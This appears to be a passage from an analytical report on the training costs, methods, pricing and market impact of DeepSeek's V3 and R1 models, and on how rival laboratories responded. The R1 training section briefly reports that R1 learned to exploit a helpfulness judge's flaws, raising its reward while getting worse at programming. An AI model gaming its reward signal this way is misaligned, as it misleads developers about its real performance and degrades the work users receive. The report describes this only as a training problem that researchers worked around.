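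The two models also have different strengths. In DeepSeek's tests of the models before post-training, V3 scored 61.6 on a set of mathematics problems and Llama 49.0. Llama was slightly better at reading comprehension and at text prediction, with 0.542 bits per byte against V3's 0.548 (lower is better). DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in its training text, which would help on the tests where V3 leads. It also trained V3 after Meta trained Llama and could learn from what Meta had published.

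The comparison is good evidence that a mixture-of-experts model can match one that uses much more compute. Neither figure includes research, so the comparison doesn't show how much either company spent developing its model.

### What DeepSeek spent in total

DeepSeek wrote that its figure excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or replace one component to see what it contributes, as in the tests of load balancing and multi-token prediction. According to Heise's *DeepSeek*, latent attention alone took months to develop.

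Estimates of the full cost differ enormously, mostly because they cover different things:

| What the sum covers | Estimate | Source and method |
|---|---|---|
| Final training of V3 | $5.6 million | DeepSeek: chip-hours at an assumed rent |
| Pretraining experiments for V3 | $11–22 million | Lambert: two to four times the published compute, priced here at $2 per chip-hour |
| All research compute behind V3 | $25–58 million | Published cost divided by the shares that Denain and Wu found at three other companies |
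| One year of running DeepSeek | about $500 million | Lambert: chips, electricity and staff |
| Servers available to DeepSeek | about $1.6 billion | SemiAnalysis, reported by Heise: a count of 60,000 chips |

Lambert based his multiple on the thousands of small test runs that laboratories normally do before a large one. His own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models for one release. He had no records of DeepSeek's experiments, so the multiple is an informed guess. The third row assumes that DeepSeek divided its compute as OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai did, but DeepSeek may have been more frugal.

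For the yearly figure, Lambert started from other people's estimates that DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 to 50,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. He thought this compute would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He then allowed for electricity and a large staff, since the V3 report lists 139 technical authors. He warned that he knew little about the cost of doing business in China.

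SemiAnalysis counted 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s (a later chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market) and 10,000 H100s from the grey market. DeepSeek's reports on V3 and R1 mention only H800s and A100s, so the H100s are the most doubtful part of the count. The $1.6 billion excludes salaries and running costs, but it covers several years of work on many models and serving users. If the servers lose 28 per cent of their value a year, as Cottier and colleagues assume for AI chips, they cost about $450 million a year. That is close to Lambert's total, but the two estimates are not independent, because Lambert took his upper figure for the number of chips from Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis.

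By September 2025, estimates for V3 still ranged from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The estimates differ largely because they include different shares of the company's spending on hardware and earlier research. The lower end is more plausible for V3 itself, and the upper end is closer to the cost of running a laboratory that can produce it.

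### How DeepSeek trained R1

V3 normally answers a question directly, while R1 first writes out its reasoning, often over thousands of tokens. OpenAI had introduced this kind of reasoning model with o1 in September 2024 but kept its training method secret. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how R1 was trained.

They began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which they trained from the pretrained version of V3 by reinforcement learning alone. Each training step used 32 questions in subjects where software can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. The software gave a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for following the required format. It then compared each answer with the other 15:

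A = (r − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Here r is the reward for one answer, and A determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. Training makes answers like the correct ones more likely, but limits how much the model can change in one step. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the question provides no signal.

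This method, GRPO, takes less compute than the usual alternative, PPO, because PPO needs a second model of about the same size to predict the reward. When the researchers compared the two on a small model, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, but the tuning also takes compute.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps. Its answers became longer, and it increasingly checked and corrected its own work, although the researchers had given it no examples of such reasoning. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions.

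R1 was meant to fix these problems, and training it took four stages:

1. The researchers selected correct, readable answers from R1-Zero and had people and language models rewrite the reasoning in a more natural style. They trained V3's pretrained version on a few thousand of these examples.
2. They ran reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. They collected about 800,000 examples, of which 600,000 were reasoning problems that the model had solved correctly, and trained the pretrained version of V3 on them.
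4. They ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

Software can't check whether an answer is helpful, so in the last stage another model judged helpfulness. Guo and colleagues found that R1 could learn to exploit the judge's flaws, earning higher rewards while getting worse at programming, so they used the judge's rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. The method works best where answers are easy to verify, and they regard other kinds of tasks as an open problem.

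R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and o1 scored 79.2. The two were also close in competitive programming. o1 led on graduate-level science questions, by 75.7 per cent to 71.5, and on factual questions, by 47.0 to 30.1. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty using the model from mainland China, so the companies may not have tested under the same conditions. In late January, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from unnamed models, after the rankings were adjusted for answer style.

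R1 also benefited from work not counted in its training cost. V3's pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and some of its web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it collected these pages through ordinary web crawling and did not deliberately add OpenAI's outputs, but it acknowledges that V3 may have gained some knowledge from other companies' models this way.

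### What R1 cost to train

DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 in January 2025. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported that the first figure appeared in September 2025, when the journal Nature published the research. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours. Creating the training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours, and training R1 took 41,000. At $2 per chip-hour, the total of 147,000 chip-hours cost $294,000.

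That is the cost of turning V3 into R1. It excludes the roughly $6 million spent on V3, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out. The published runs for both models total 2.935 million chip-hours, or $5.87 million. The reinforcement learning added only about 5 per cent, because V3 already had most of the necessary knowledge.

The $294,000 also excludes staff costs, including those for the people who rewrote and checked examples, and the cost of preliminary experiments on A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model. CTV News compared the figure with a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundational models had cost much more than $100 million. The comparison is misleading because Altman was talking about the kind of large model that DeepSeek already had when it started on R1.

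### What users paid

These were the list prices per million tokens in early 2025:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (from 8 February) | $0.27 | $1.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| OpenAI o1 | $15.00 | $60.00 |

R1's input and output tokens each cost about a twenty-seventh as much as o1's. The companies charged for reasoning tokens as output, so a task would have cost the same on both models only if R1 used about 27 times as many tokens. Guo and colleagues admit that R1 sometimes reasoned far too long about simple questions, but a difference that large is unlikely.

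The price gap doesn't measure a gap in efficiency, because OpenAI has never published o1's size or what it costs to run. DeepSeek's own prices are more informative. R1 has the same number of active parameters as V3 and needs about the same compute per token, yet DeepSeek charged twice as much for it. If V3's price covered its costs, R1's price probably left a large margin. V3 cost twice as much as DeepSeek's previous model for input and four times as much for output, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's much weaker GPT-4o mini was cheaper than V3.

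### What the two releases established

DeepSeek showed that a laboratory with restricted chips could come close to the best models available to the public and match much of o1's performance about four months after OpenAI first showed o1. Anyone could download DeepSeek's models and test their quality. The chip-hours are DeepSeek's own claim, but they fit the size of the model and the amount of training text. Users had downloaded R1 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face 10.9 million times by September 2025, Scientific American reported. DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

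The $5.6 million figure was accurate for what it covered, but many people took it for the cost of developing a frontier model. When V3 was released, Willison wrote that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. That is correct for a company that already has the chips, the software, a tested design and a reasoning model to supply training examples, but a newcomer would have to pay for all of these. Buying 2,048 chips alone would cost about $61 million at $30,000 each, the price Lambert uses for an H100. Lambert expected that training a model as good as V3 would actually cost about $5.5 million within a few years, as more of the tools and knowledge became public.

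When investors sold technology shares in late January 2025 after R1's release, the only training cost DeepSeek had published was for V3, not R1.

The figure is also a poor guide to how much compute the next frontier models would need. Amodei argued that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend of falling costs. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called DeepSeek's budget "a joke" because it was so small for a model of this quality, but still expected frontier laboratories to need large clusters of chips.

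## The 2025 argument over whether cheaper models reduce spending

On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17 per cent. The company lost $593 billion of market value, according to Carew, Cooper and Banerjee's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. That was more than twice the previous one-day record for a Wall Street company, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. Nvidia sells most of the chips that laboratories use to train and run models, so its share price partly reflects how much investors expect the industry to spend.

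Shares in other data-centre suppliers also fell heavily. The chipmaker Broadcom lost 17.4 per cent, the data-centre equipment maker Vertiv 29.9 per cent and the power company Vistra 28.3 per cent. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, lost only 2.1 and 4.2 per cent. One would expect this pattern if investors thought AI companies would build less, since suppliers would lose sales while the buyers would at least save money. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at the investment firm Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that DeepSeek could mean less demand for chips, power and large data centres.

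Some of the alarm came from a poor comparison. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, put the cost of V3's final training run at 3 to 5 per cent of what OpenAI had reportedly spent developing o1, a reasoning model.

Investors also had reasons to sell Nvidia that had little to do with total spending. On 24 January a blogger, Jeffrey Emanuel, published a 12,000-word case for betting against the company, in which DeepSeek was one of several threats. Two well-known investors shared it with their millions of followers, according to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*. *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia* (Willison, 2025) summarised Emanuel's account of what protected Nvidia from competitors, including its software and the fast connections between its chips. If those protections weakened, Nvidia could lose sales to other chipmakers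 even if laboratories spent as much as before, but that would not explain why power companies' shares fell too.

The size of the fall is a poor guide to how much less spending investors expected. Nvidia's shares traded at 56 times its annual earnings because investors expected years of rapid growth, so even a modest cut to their forecasts could lower the price a lot. Some professional investors thought the market had overreacted. Daniel Morgan, whose firm owned almost a million Nvidia shares, argued that DeepSeek's model was for phones and personal computers, while the real money was in chips for data centres. But the full versions of V3 and R1 need data-centre chips. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities argued more convincingly that releasing a competitive chatbot is much easier than building the infrastructure to sell AI to large companies.

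### What the largest buyers planned to spend

The biggest buyers of chips reported their results over the following two weeks. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025), on 29 January, finance chief Susan Li forecast capital expenditure of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025. That was up to 10 per cent above the rate of the previous quarter, when Meta spent $14.8 billion. Most of the money was for Meta's core business of social networks and advertising, which depends much less on the price of language models than a business like OpenAI's does.

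Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it was "way too early" to know what DeepSeek meant for infrastructure spending. He still expected heavy investment to be an advantage but said "it's possible that we'll learn otherwise at some point", according to Constellation Research's *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering and business*. The Stack reported that he also said Meta was still digesting DeepSeek's new methods and hoped to adopt some of them. Meta planned to become more efficient without cutting its budget.

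Microsoft (2025) reported the same day that it had spent $22.6 billion on capital expenditure in three months. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, expected similar amounts in each of the next two quarters, according to Data Center Dynamics. Chief executive Satya Nadella said that better software typically made each new generation of models more than ten times cheaper to run for the same performance, and that better hardware added a more than twofold gain per generation. He expected "exponentially more demand" as AI became more efficient. Asked about DeepSeek, he said its innovations were real and everyone would soon be using them, which he called good news for Microsoft (CRN, *Microsoft Q2 2025 Earnings*).

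Nadella had a commercial reason for optimism. Microsoft rents computing power to other companies, so it earns money from heavy use of AI, whoever makes the model. It added R1 to its model catalogue on the day of the call. It also had more customers for AI than it could serve, and its revenue from AI services had grown 157 per cent in a year.

Alphabet told investors on 4 February that it would spend about $75 billion in 2025, and Amazon indicated on 6 February that it would spend about $100 billion. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said that falling costs would make more uses of AI practical. Andy Jassy of Amazon said that when computing gets cheaper, companies find more to do with it and usually end up spending more in total.

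These plans are weak evidence of how the four companies judged DeepSeek. Meta announced its figure the week before the market fell, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, although V3 had been public for about four weeks by then. More than half of Microsoft's spending on cloud computing and AI went to assets that it expects to earn money from for at least 15 years, and a company can't redesign a programme like that in a few days. The announcements still show that none of the four saw DeepSeek as a reason for an immediate cut.

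### Amodei's case for more spending

Dario Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* on the day of the Meta and Microsoft earnings calls. He called the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling" and argued that cheaper training leads companies to spend more.

Amodei illustrated this with invented numbers, in which a model that costs $1 million to train can solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. If a laboratory doubled its efficiency and still spent $100 million, instead of halving its spending, its model would solve about 66 per cent. Amodei believes that the extra capability is nearly always worth more than the saving, because a tenfold increase in training can be the difference between undergraduate and doctoral skill. He concluded that companies put the entire saving into smarter models and stop only when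 they run out of money.

His second argument was that V3 was no surprise. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. DeepSeek trained V3 several months after Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so he expected an equally good model to cost three to four times less by then. He also judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by about a factor of two in training compute. Together, these estimates put V3's expected cost at about one-eighth of Sonnet's.

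Amodei said only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If it cost $30 million, V3's published cost of $5.6 million was 5.4 times lower, a smaller drop than he expected. If it cost $50 million, V3's cost was almost nine times lower, slightly better than the trend. The comparison depends even more on the assumed trend. In 2020, Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of only 1.68 a year, and at that rate V3 would be well ahead of expectations. He thought progress had sped up significantly since then, and his estimate of 4x a year also includes better engineering and hardware.

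Amodei predicted on ChinaTalk that several companies would soon make models of V3's quality very cheaply, and that the same companies, probably including DeepSeek, would spend much more on stronger ones. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and needs investors to keep funding larger models. His essay also defended American limits on chip sales to China, limits that matter less if good models need few chips. However, he disclosed information that outsiders lacked, such as the rough cost of Sonnet, and credited DeepSeek with real engineering innovations.

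### Barnett's case for more spending

Matthew Barnett reached a similar conclusion from economic history and theory in an essay for Epoch AI. He wrote that the compute needed to reach a given level of pretraining performance had been falling about threefold a year, yet spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold over the same period. That could not have happened if efficiency always reduced spending.

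The record is weaker evidence that efficiency caused the increase in spending. Spending might have grown just as fast with slower progress in algorithms, because new products were attracting customers and investors anyway. Barnett offered two reasons to think efficiency contributed. One was the performance effect, since a large training run becomes more attractive when it produces a better model. He also expected V3's main innovations, including latent attention and its method of balancing the load between experts, to keep working in much larger runs. Distillation, by contrast, mostly helps others catch up and gives leaders little reason to train larger models.

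His other reason was that AI can replace things businesses already pay for, especially human work. Suppose a law firm uses AI to review contracts and the price of AI halves. If the firm hands over enough work that paralegals used to do, its AI bill rises. If it only uses AI to check its lawyers' spelling, it has no more work to hand over and the bill falls. Economists call AI a gross substitute for labour in the first case and a gross complement in the second. The dividing line is an elasticity of substitution of one, where a 1 per cent fall in the price of AI relative to labour raises its use relative to labour by 1 per cent.

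Barnett expected AI to become a strong substitute for human labor. Americans spend about 0.6 per cent of GDP on computing hardware, while wages and other pay account for about 60 per cent. If AI could do every job, he argued, spending on compute might rise a hundredfold to match the wage bill. His argument concerns systems that did not exist in 2025, and it does not follow from the low cost of training DeepSeek's V3.

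### When lower prices raise total spending

Nadella had invoked the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Barnett thought the comparison misleading. Most studies of modern energy markets find that people use somewhat more energy when efficiency improves, but not enough to cancel the saving. More efficient cars, for example, tend to reduce spending on fuel, although more efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it overall.

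A short calculation shows what the paradox requires. Let P be the price per token and e the price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If e stays the same at every price, then

use = kP⁻ᵉ

where k is a constant that reflects the size of the market. Spending is price multiplied by use:

spending = P × kP⁻ᵉ = kP¹⁻ᵉ

When the price falls to a fifth, use is multiplied by 5ᵉ and spending by 5ᵉ ÷ 5:

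| Price elasticity e | Use is multiplied by | Spending is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 11.2 | 2.2 |

Use rises in every row, but spending rises only when e is greater than 1. A company that reports a surge in tokens after a price cut has therefore shown some rebound, but not necessarily the Jevons paradox. When AI is a small share of business spending, Barnett's condition is almost the same, because a substitution elasticity above 1 then implies a price elasticity above 1. Nadella's expectation of exponentially more demand implies rising spending only if e is above 1, and he gave no estimate of e in his prepared remarks.

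The elasticity has to describe the whole market. If DeepSeek cuts its price and customers move to it from OpenAI, DeepSeek's sales may rise tenfold while total use hardly changes. The elasticity can also change over time. A company that has already automated all its routine translation will not translate ten times as much when the price falls again, though it may find other uses for the model.

The demand for chips also depends on why the price fell. If a seller needs only a fifth of the compute for each token and passes on the whole saving, chip-hours change by the same factor as spending. At e = 0.5, the industry would need only 45 per cent of the chip-hours it used before. But if the seller makes the same price cut by accepting a smaller profit, each token takes as much compute as before. The industry then needs 2.2 times as many chip-hours, which can benefit Nvidia, even as the sellers'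 revenue falls by more than half.

### What cheaper tokens do to the design of agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a model repeatedly to complete a job, for example by planning, searching for information and checking its work. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built a mathematical model of the AI industry in which agent developers respond to lower prices by designing agents that use more tokens per job. Spending could then rise even if the number of jobs grew only slowly.

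They split the price elasticity into two parts. The first is how much more output companies produce when tokens get cheaper. The second is how much more complex they make their agents, multiplied by how many extra tokens the added complexity uses. Suppose a 1 per cent price cut raises output by 0.6 per cent, and making an agent 1 per cent more complex increases its token use by 0.8 per cent. If the price cut also leads companies to make their agents 0.5 per cent more complex, token use rises by 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 per cent, which offsets the lower price. Spending rises if they add more complexity than that and falls if they add less.

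Zhang and Zhang then simulated a market with four model developers and 50 agent companies, and halved the price of tokens. The agent companies increased their agents' reasoning depth by 45 per cent, memory use by 38 per cent and use of outside tools by 25 per cent. The price elasticity was 1.42. With e at that value in the formula above, halving the price would raise spending by about a third.

The 1.42 comes from the model's assumptions. Zhang and Zhang describe the simulation as empirical support for the paradox, but they observed no real customers. They assumed that a more complex design makes an agent more productive, with diminishing returns, and chose the numbers that set the strength of this effect. They ran 500 more simulations with some parameters altered by up to 20 per cent, but those runs tested how concentrated the market becomes and did not vary the assumptions about agents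 that produce the 1.42.

In the same economic model, developers have a reason to keep training better AI models even if demand doesn't grow. Customers choose partly by how good an AI model is compared with its rivals, so a developer that stops improving its models loses business as others improve theirs. In one simulation, a leader with a quarter of the market stopped investing and lost almost all its customers within three years. Zhang and Zhang reported that the leader's model lost 23 per cent of its value a year, as their theory predicted. But that prediction used a value of 1.5 for the parameter that sets how fast a model loses value as the frontier moves, while their own calibration had given about 2.8. With 2.8, the predicted loss is 36 per cent a year. It is plausible that models lose value quickly, but the simulation is weak evidence of how quickly.

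### The case for less spending

The simplest argument that cheaper models reduce spending is that companies need fewer chips to deliver the same product. Trask, in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, argued that forecasts of chip demand treat wasteful computing as a permanent need. He noted that Karpathy had trained a copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, for $20 in mid-2024, and that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had reported that the cost of using language models was falling tenfold a year. These examples show that the old products got much cheaper to make, but whether chip demand falls depends on how people use the freed chips.

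Barnett's essay develops the argument further, though he did not expect it to apply. The inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. For decades spending rose as computing got cheaper, from a negligible share of the American economy in 1959 to about 1 per cent in 2000. After the dot-com crash, the share declined even though computers kept getting cheaper. One likely reason is that most people who wanted a computer or a mobile phone already had one, and a second phone is of little use. AI could follow the same path. Once nearly everyone has a good assistant for routine tasks, a method that halves the assistant's compute would mainly halve the number of chips needed to run it.

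The AI industry could therefore have an elasticity above 1 for years and then drop below it. Nobody in 1995 could have predicted the turning point by extending the trend in computer spending. Barnett responds that AI differs from earlier computers because it may be able to do whole jobs. Someone who doubts that AI will improve much beyond a good chatbot has reason to expect spending to fall.

A second argument that spending will fall is that rivals can copy a frontier model quickly. A laboratory recovers the cost of such a model by charging more than its rivals until they catch up. Suppose training a model costs $500 million and being ahead brings in an extra $100 million a month after serving costs. If rivals need 12 months to match it, the laboratory earns $1.2 billion and makes a profit. If they need four months, roughly the gap between OpenAI's first showing of o1 and the release of R1,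 it earns $400 million and loses money. Cheaper training can offset this, because the same model might now cost only $250 million, and $400 million would then cover it. Copying reduces investment when it cuts the leader's extra earnings by more than efficiency cuts the cost of training.

The evidence that investors were thinking this way in January 2025 is thin. After Microsoft's results, Rebecca Wettemann, an analyst at Valoir, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that DeepSeek's release showed AI would become more of a commodity, with little difference between suppliers' models. She wanted Microsoft to invest in the software around the models, such as security and customisation. Amodei expected copying to be easy only until companies spent hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on reinforcement learning. This stage of training was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought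 huge gains, so several companies with a good pretrained model could match o1.

Investors can also force a laboratory to spend less. Amodei's account allows for this, since he says that companies spend up to the limit of their financial resources. Even a company as rich as Microsoft was under strain. Its free cash flow, the money left after paying for operations and investments, fell 29 per cent from a year earlier to $6.5 billion. SiliconANGLE reported that some investors feared Microsoft had backed the wrong approach by supporting OpenAI and its infrastructure. Bakst (2025), in *Microsoft’s AI grew 157% year over year, but it’s not fast enough*, wrote that DeepSeek had left shareholders hard to please. Meta and Microsoft could still pay for their plans largely from existing profits, but a loss of investor confidence would sooner affect companies that depended on raising new money, as OpenAI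 and Anthropic did.

### Why more use may not pay for more training

Nadella and Amodei both expected more spending, but on different things, and one could be right even if the other was wrong. Nadella mainly argued that customers would use more AI as it got cheaper, which would raise spending on inference. Amodei argued that laboratories would put their savings into better models.

Imagine a laboratory that sells 100 million units of tokens at $1 a unit. It spends 40 cents to serve each one, leaving $60 million to put towards training. A competitor then releases a similar open-weight model, and hosting companies drive the price down to 20 cents. Better software cuts the cost of serving a unit to 18 cents. With an elasticity of 1.5, the results for the whole market are:

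| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 100 million | 1,118 million |
| Revenue | $100 million | $224 million |
| Cost of serving users | $40 million | $201 million |
| Left over | $60 million | $22 million |

Customers spend more than twice as much, and sellers need about five times as much computing capacity if its price has not changed. Chipmakers and companies that rent out servers do very well. But the money that could pay for training has fallen by almost two-thirds, and part of it now goes to hosting companies that don't train models. If the laboratory funds research from its sales, it has to cut its next training run or persuade investors to cover the difference.

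A laboratory can escape this if its newest model does things that the cheap one can't. Rebound may even help, since a company that gets used to running agents on cheap models might later pay for a better model to do harder work. But it might also decide that more attempts by the cheap model are good enough. The elasticity for all tokens combined doesn't show whether customers will pay for the better model or keep using the cheap one.

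Training can also grow without a rebound. Investors may pay for a larger model because they expect it to open new markets, as Barnett hoped, or because they fear falling behind. Training then depends more on their expectations about the next model than on sales of existing ones.

Total capital expenditure makes it hard to tell these possibilities apart, because companies can use many of the same chips for training and inference. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Weighs In on DeepSeek and AI Spending* explained Zuckerberg's caution partly by noting that the industry was shifting towards inference while DeepSeek's savings were in pretraining. This overstates the contrast, since V3's compressed cache also makes it cheaper to run, but the shift still matters for interpreting the spending plans. Microsoft's $22.6 billion paid for buildings and servers that could be used for training or inference, and Nadella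 said the company would keep adjusting the balance between them.

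## How the large labs changed their research after January 2025

DeepSeek had published its methods in detail, so its rivals could copy whatever worked. A large lab gains less from a published method that it already had.

### Why the order of discovery matters

Suppose Lab A has 100 units of compute, Lab B has 10, and there is a way to train models five times as efficiently. The table shows each lab's effective compute:

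| Who has the 5x method | Lab A | Lab B | Lab A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| Only B, which found it first | 100 | 50 | 2 to 1 |
| Both, after B publishes it and A adopts it | 500 | 50 | 10 to 1 |
| Only A, which found it first and keeps it secret | 500 | 10 | 50 to 1 |

While only lab B has the method, lab A could restore its old lead by buying another 400 units of compute. If B publishes the method, A can get the same result with some engineering work, so it makes sense for A to pause other research for a few weeks and study what B did. A does better still if it finds such methods before B and keeps them secret.

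Outsiders can misjudge which lab is more efficient because they see only what labs publish. If A had found the method a year earlier and kept it secret, B's discovery would cut A's lead from 50-to-1 to 10-to-1, and A would have nothing to copy. To outsiders, B would appear to have become more efficient than A. Amodei's remark that frontier companies regularly find their own multipliers suggests that DeepSeek's rivals already had some of its methods, but their secrecy makes it hard to tell which.

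Timing helps separate DeepSeek's influence from work already under way. A company can change a price or release date within days, but needs months to design, test and train a new model.

### The first reactions at Meta and OpenAI

On 26 January 2025 the news site The Information reported that Meta had set up four "war rooms" of engineers to study DeepSeek. According to *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), two teams were to work out how DeepSeek had made its models cheaper to train and run, so that Meta could do the same with Llama. The third was to find out what data DeepSeek had trained on, and the fourth was to consider redesigning Llama along the lines of DeepSeek's models.

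One anonymous employee described the teams' tasks. The Information, citing two employees, also reported that Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, had told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model might outperform the next version of Llama. Meta's spokesperson did not deny any of this, but told The Information that the company had regularly evaluated competitors' models since forming its generative AI group. Three days later, Zuckerberg publicly described borrowing from competitors as "a part of the nature of how this works", Fortune (2025) reported.

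OpenAI staff worried about falling behind DeepSeek and partly blamed a power struggle between the research and product groups, according to a Wired report that Tangermann summarised in *OpenAI Staff Turn Guns on Each Other After DeepSeek Humiliation*. A former researcher told Wired that DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning similar to OpenAI's, but "with better data and cleaner stack", meaning better-organised software. A current employee said staff had argued over why OpenAI was building its reasoning model in an experimental codebase instead of the main one for product research.

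Wired did not name its sources, and former employees may hold grudges. If their account is right, OpenAI's problem was partly how it organised its work, which more chips would not have fixed. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI, expected DeepSeek's efficiency to have little effect on demand for compute. He told Wired that people would need less compute "per unit of intelligence" but would want more units.

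One former member of the ChatGPT team complained to Wired that OpenAI's leaders did not care about chat. A year later, the opposite complaint appeared in The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), which linked several departures to the company's focus on ChatGPT. The article also described a dispute between Jerry Tworek and Jakub Pachocki, who had both helped lead OpenAI's work on reasoning models. According to people familiar with the dispute, Pachocki thought OpenAI's existing approach to language models was more promising than Tworek's alternative.

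### The release of o3-mini

OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January, eleven days after R1. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cites Wired's report that OpenAI had moved the release forward because of R1. Tangermann went further and called the model "almost certainly" a response to DeepSeek. But OpenAI (2025) had previewed o3-mini in December 2024, before R1's release, so R1 could have affected the model's release date, its price and who could use it, but could hardly have affected how OpenAI trained it.

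With o3-mini, OpenAI let free users of ChatGPT try a reasoning model for the first time and let subscribers on two paid plans send 150 messages a day, up from 50 with the previous small model. Developers paid $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, according to Willison, which was about a fourteenth of the price of o1 and twice the price of R1. OpenAI reported that at its middle setting o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics, coding and science.

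DeepSeek may have pushed the price down, but OpenAI did not try to match R1's price. OpenAI had already been replacing expensive models with small, cheap ones since 2023, and GPT-4o mini had been a much steeper price cut.

### Llama 4 and the mixture of experts

Meta's next models, which it released on 5 April 2025, were its first to use a mixture of experts. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes two models that anyone could download, Scout and Maverick, and a much larger one, Behemoth, that was still in training:

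| | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 4% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | about 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 6% |

Meta also adopted eight-bit arithmetic. While it trained Behemoth on 32,000 chips, each chip averaged 390 trillion operations per second, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ per hour. The earlier training runs for DeepSeek's V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 both averaged about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip per hour.

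Meta used the mixture of experts both to save compute on Maverick and to train a larger model than before, Behemoth. Meta had assembled more than 30 trillion tokens of training data. If it trained Maverick on 30 trillion, the formula 6 × N × D gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the figure for V3 and less than a tenth of that for Llama 3.1 405B. On the same amount of data, Behemoth would need about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 40 per cent more than Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained Maverick partly on Behemoth's outputs, a form of distillation, so Maverick depended on a model that needed far more compute.

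Press reports give DeepSeek some credit for Meta's move to a mixture-of-experts architecture. According to The Decoder, The Information reported that Meta had debated the architecture internally and that competition from DeepSeek sped up the decision to use it in at least one Llama 4 model. Siegler quotes another report, also based on unnamed sources, that R1 had caught Meta off guard and led it to reconsider Llama's design.

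Zuckerberg's remarks make a purely DeepSeek-driven redesign less likely. On 29 January, nine days after R1 came out and about five weeks after V3, he told investors that "Llama 4 Mini is done with pretraining" and that the larger model was looking good, according to a transcript in Fortune (2025). Meta could have discarded those models and started again, as the press reports allow, but designing and training all of Llama 4 from scratch between late January and early April would have required an enormous rush. DeepSeek had also been using a mixture of experts since at least V2 in May 2024, so Meta could have considered the idea well before R1.

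Maverick also resembles V3 only in part. *Llama 4 is a technical triumph and a strategic stumble* quotes Nathan Lambert's view that the two designs are similar, with few parameters active at a time and many active experts. Meta's description fits the first point, but Maverick sends each token to one shared expert and one of 128 others, while V3 uses one shared expert and eight of 256. Maverick also alternates ordinary layers with expert layers, whereas nearly all of V3's layers are expert layers. Meta's description includes neither latent attention nor multi-token prediction, both of which V3 uses. Most likely, Meta already had a mixture-of-experts project and DeepSeek's success persuaded the company to commit to it.

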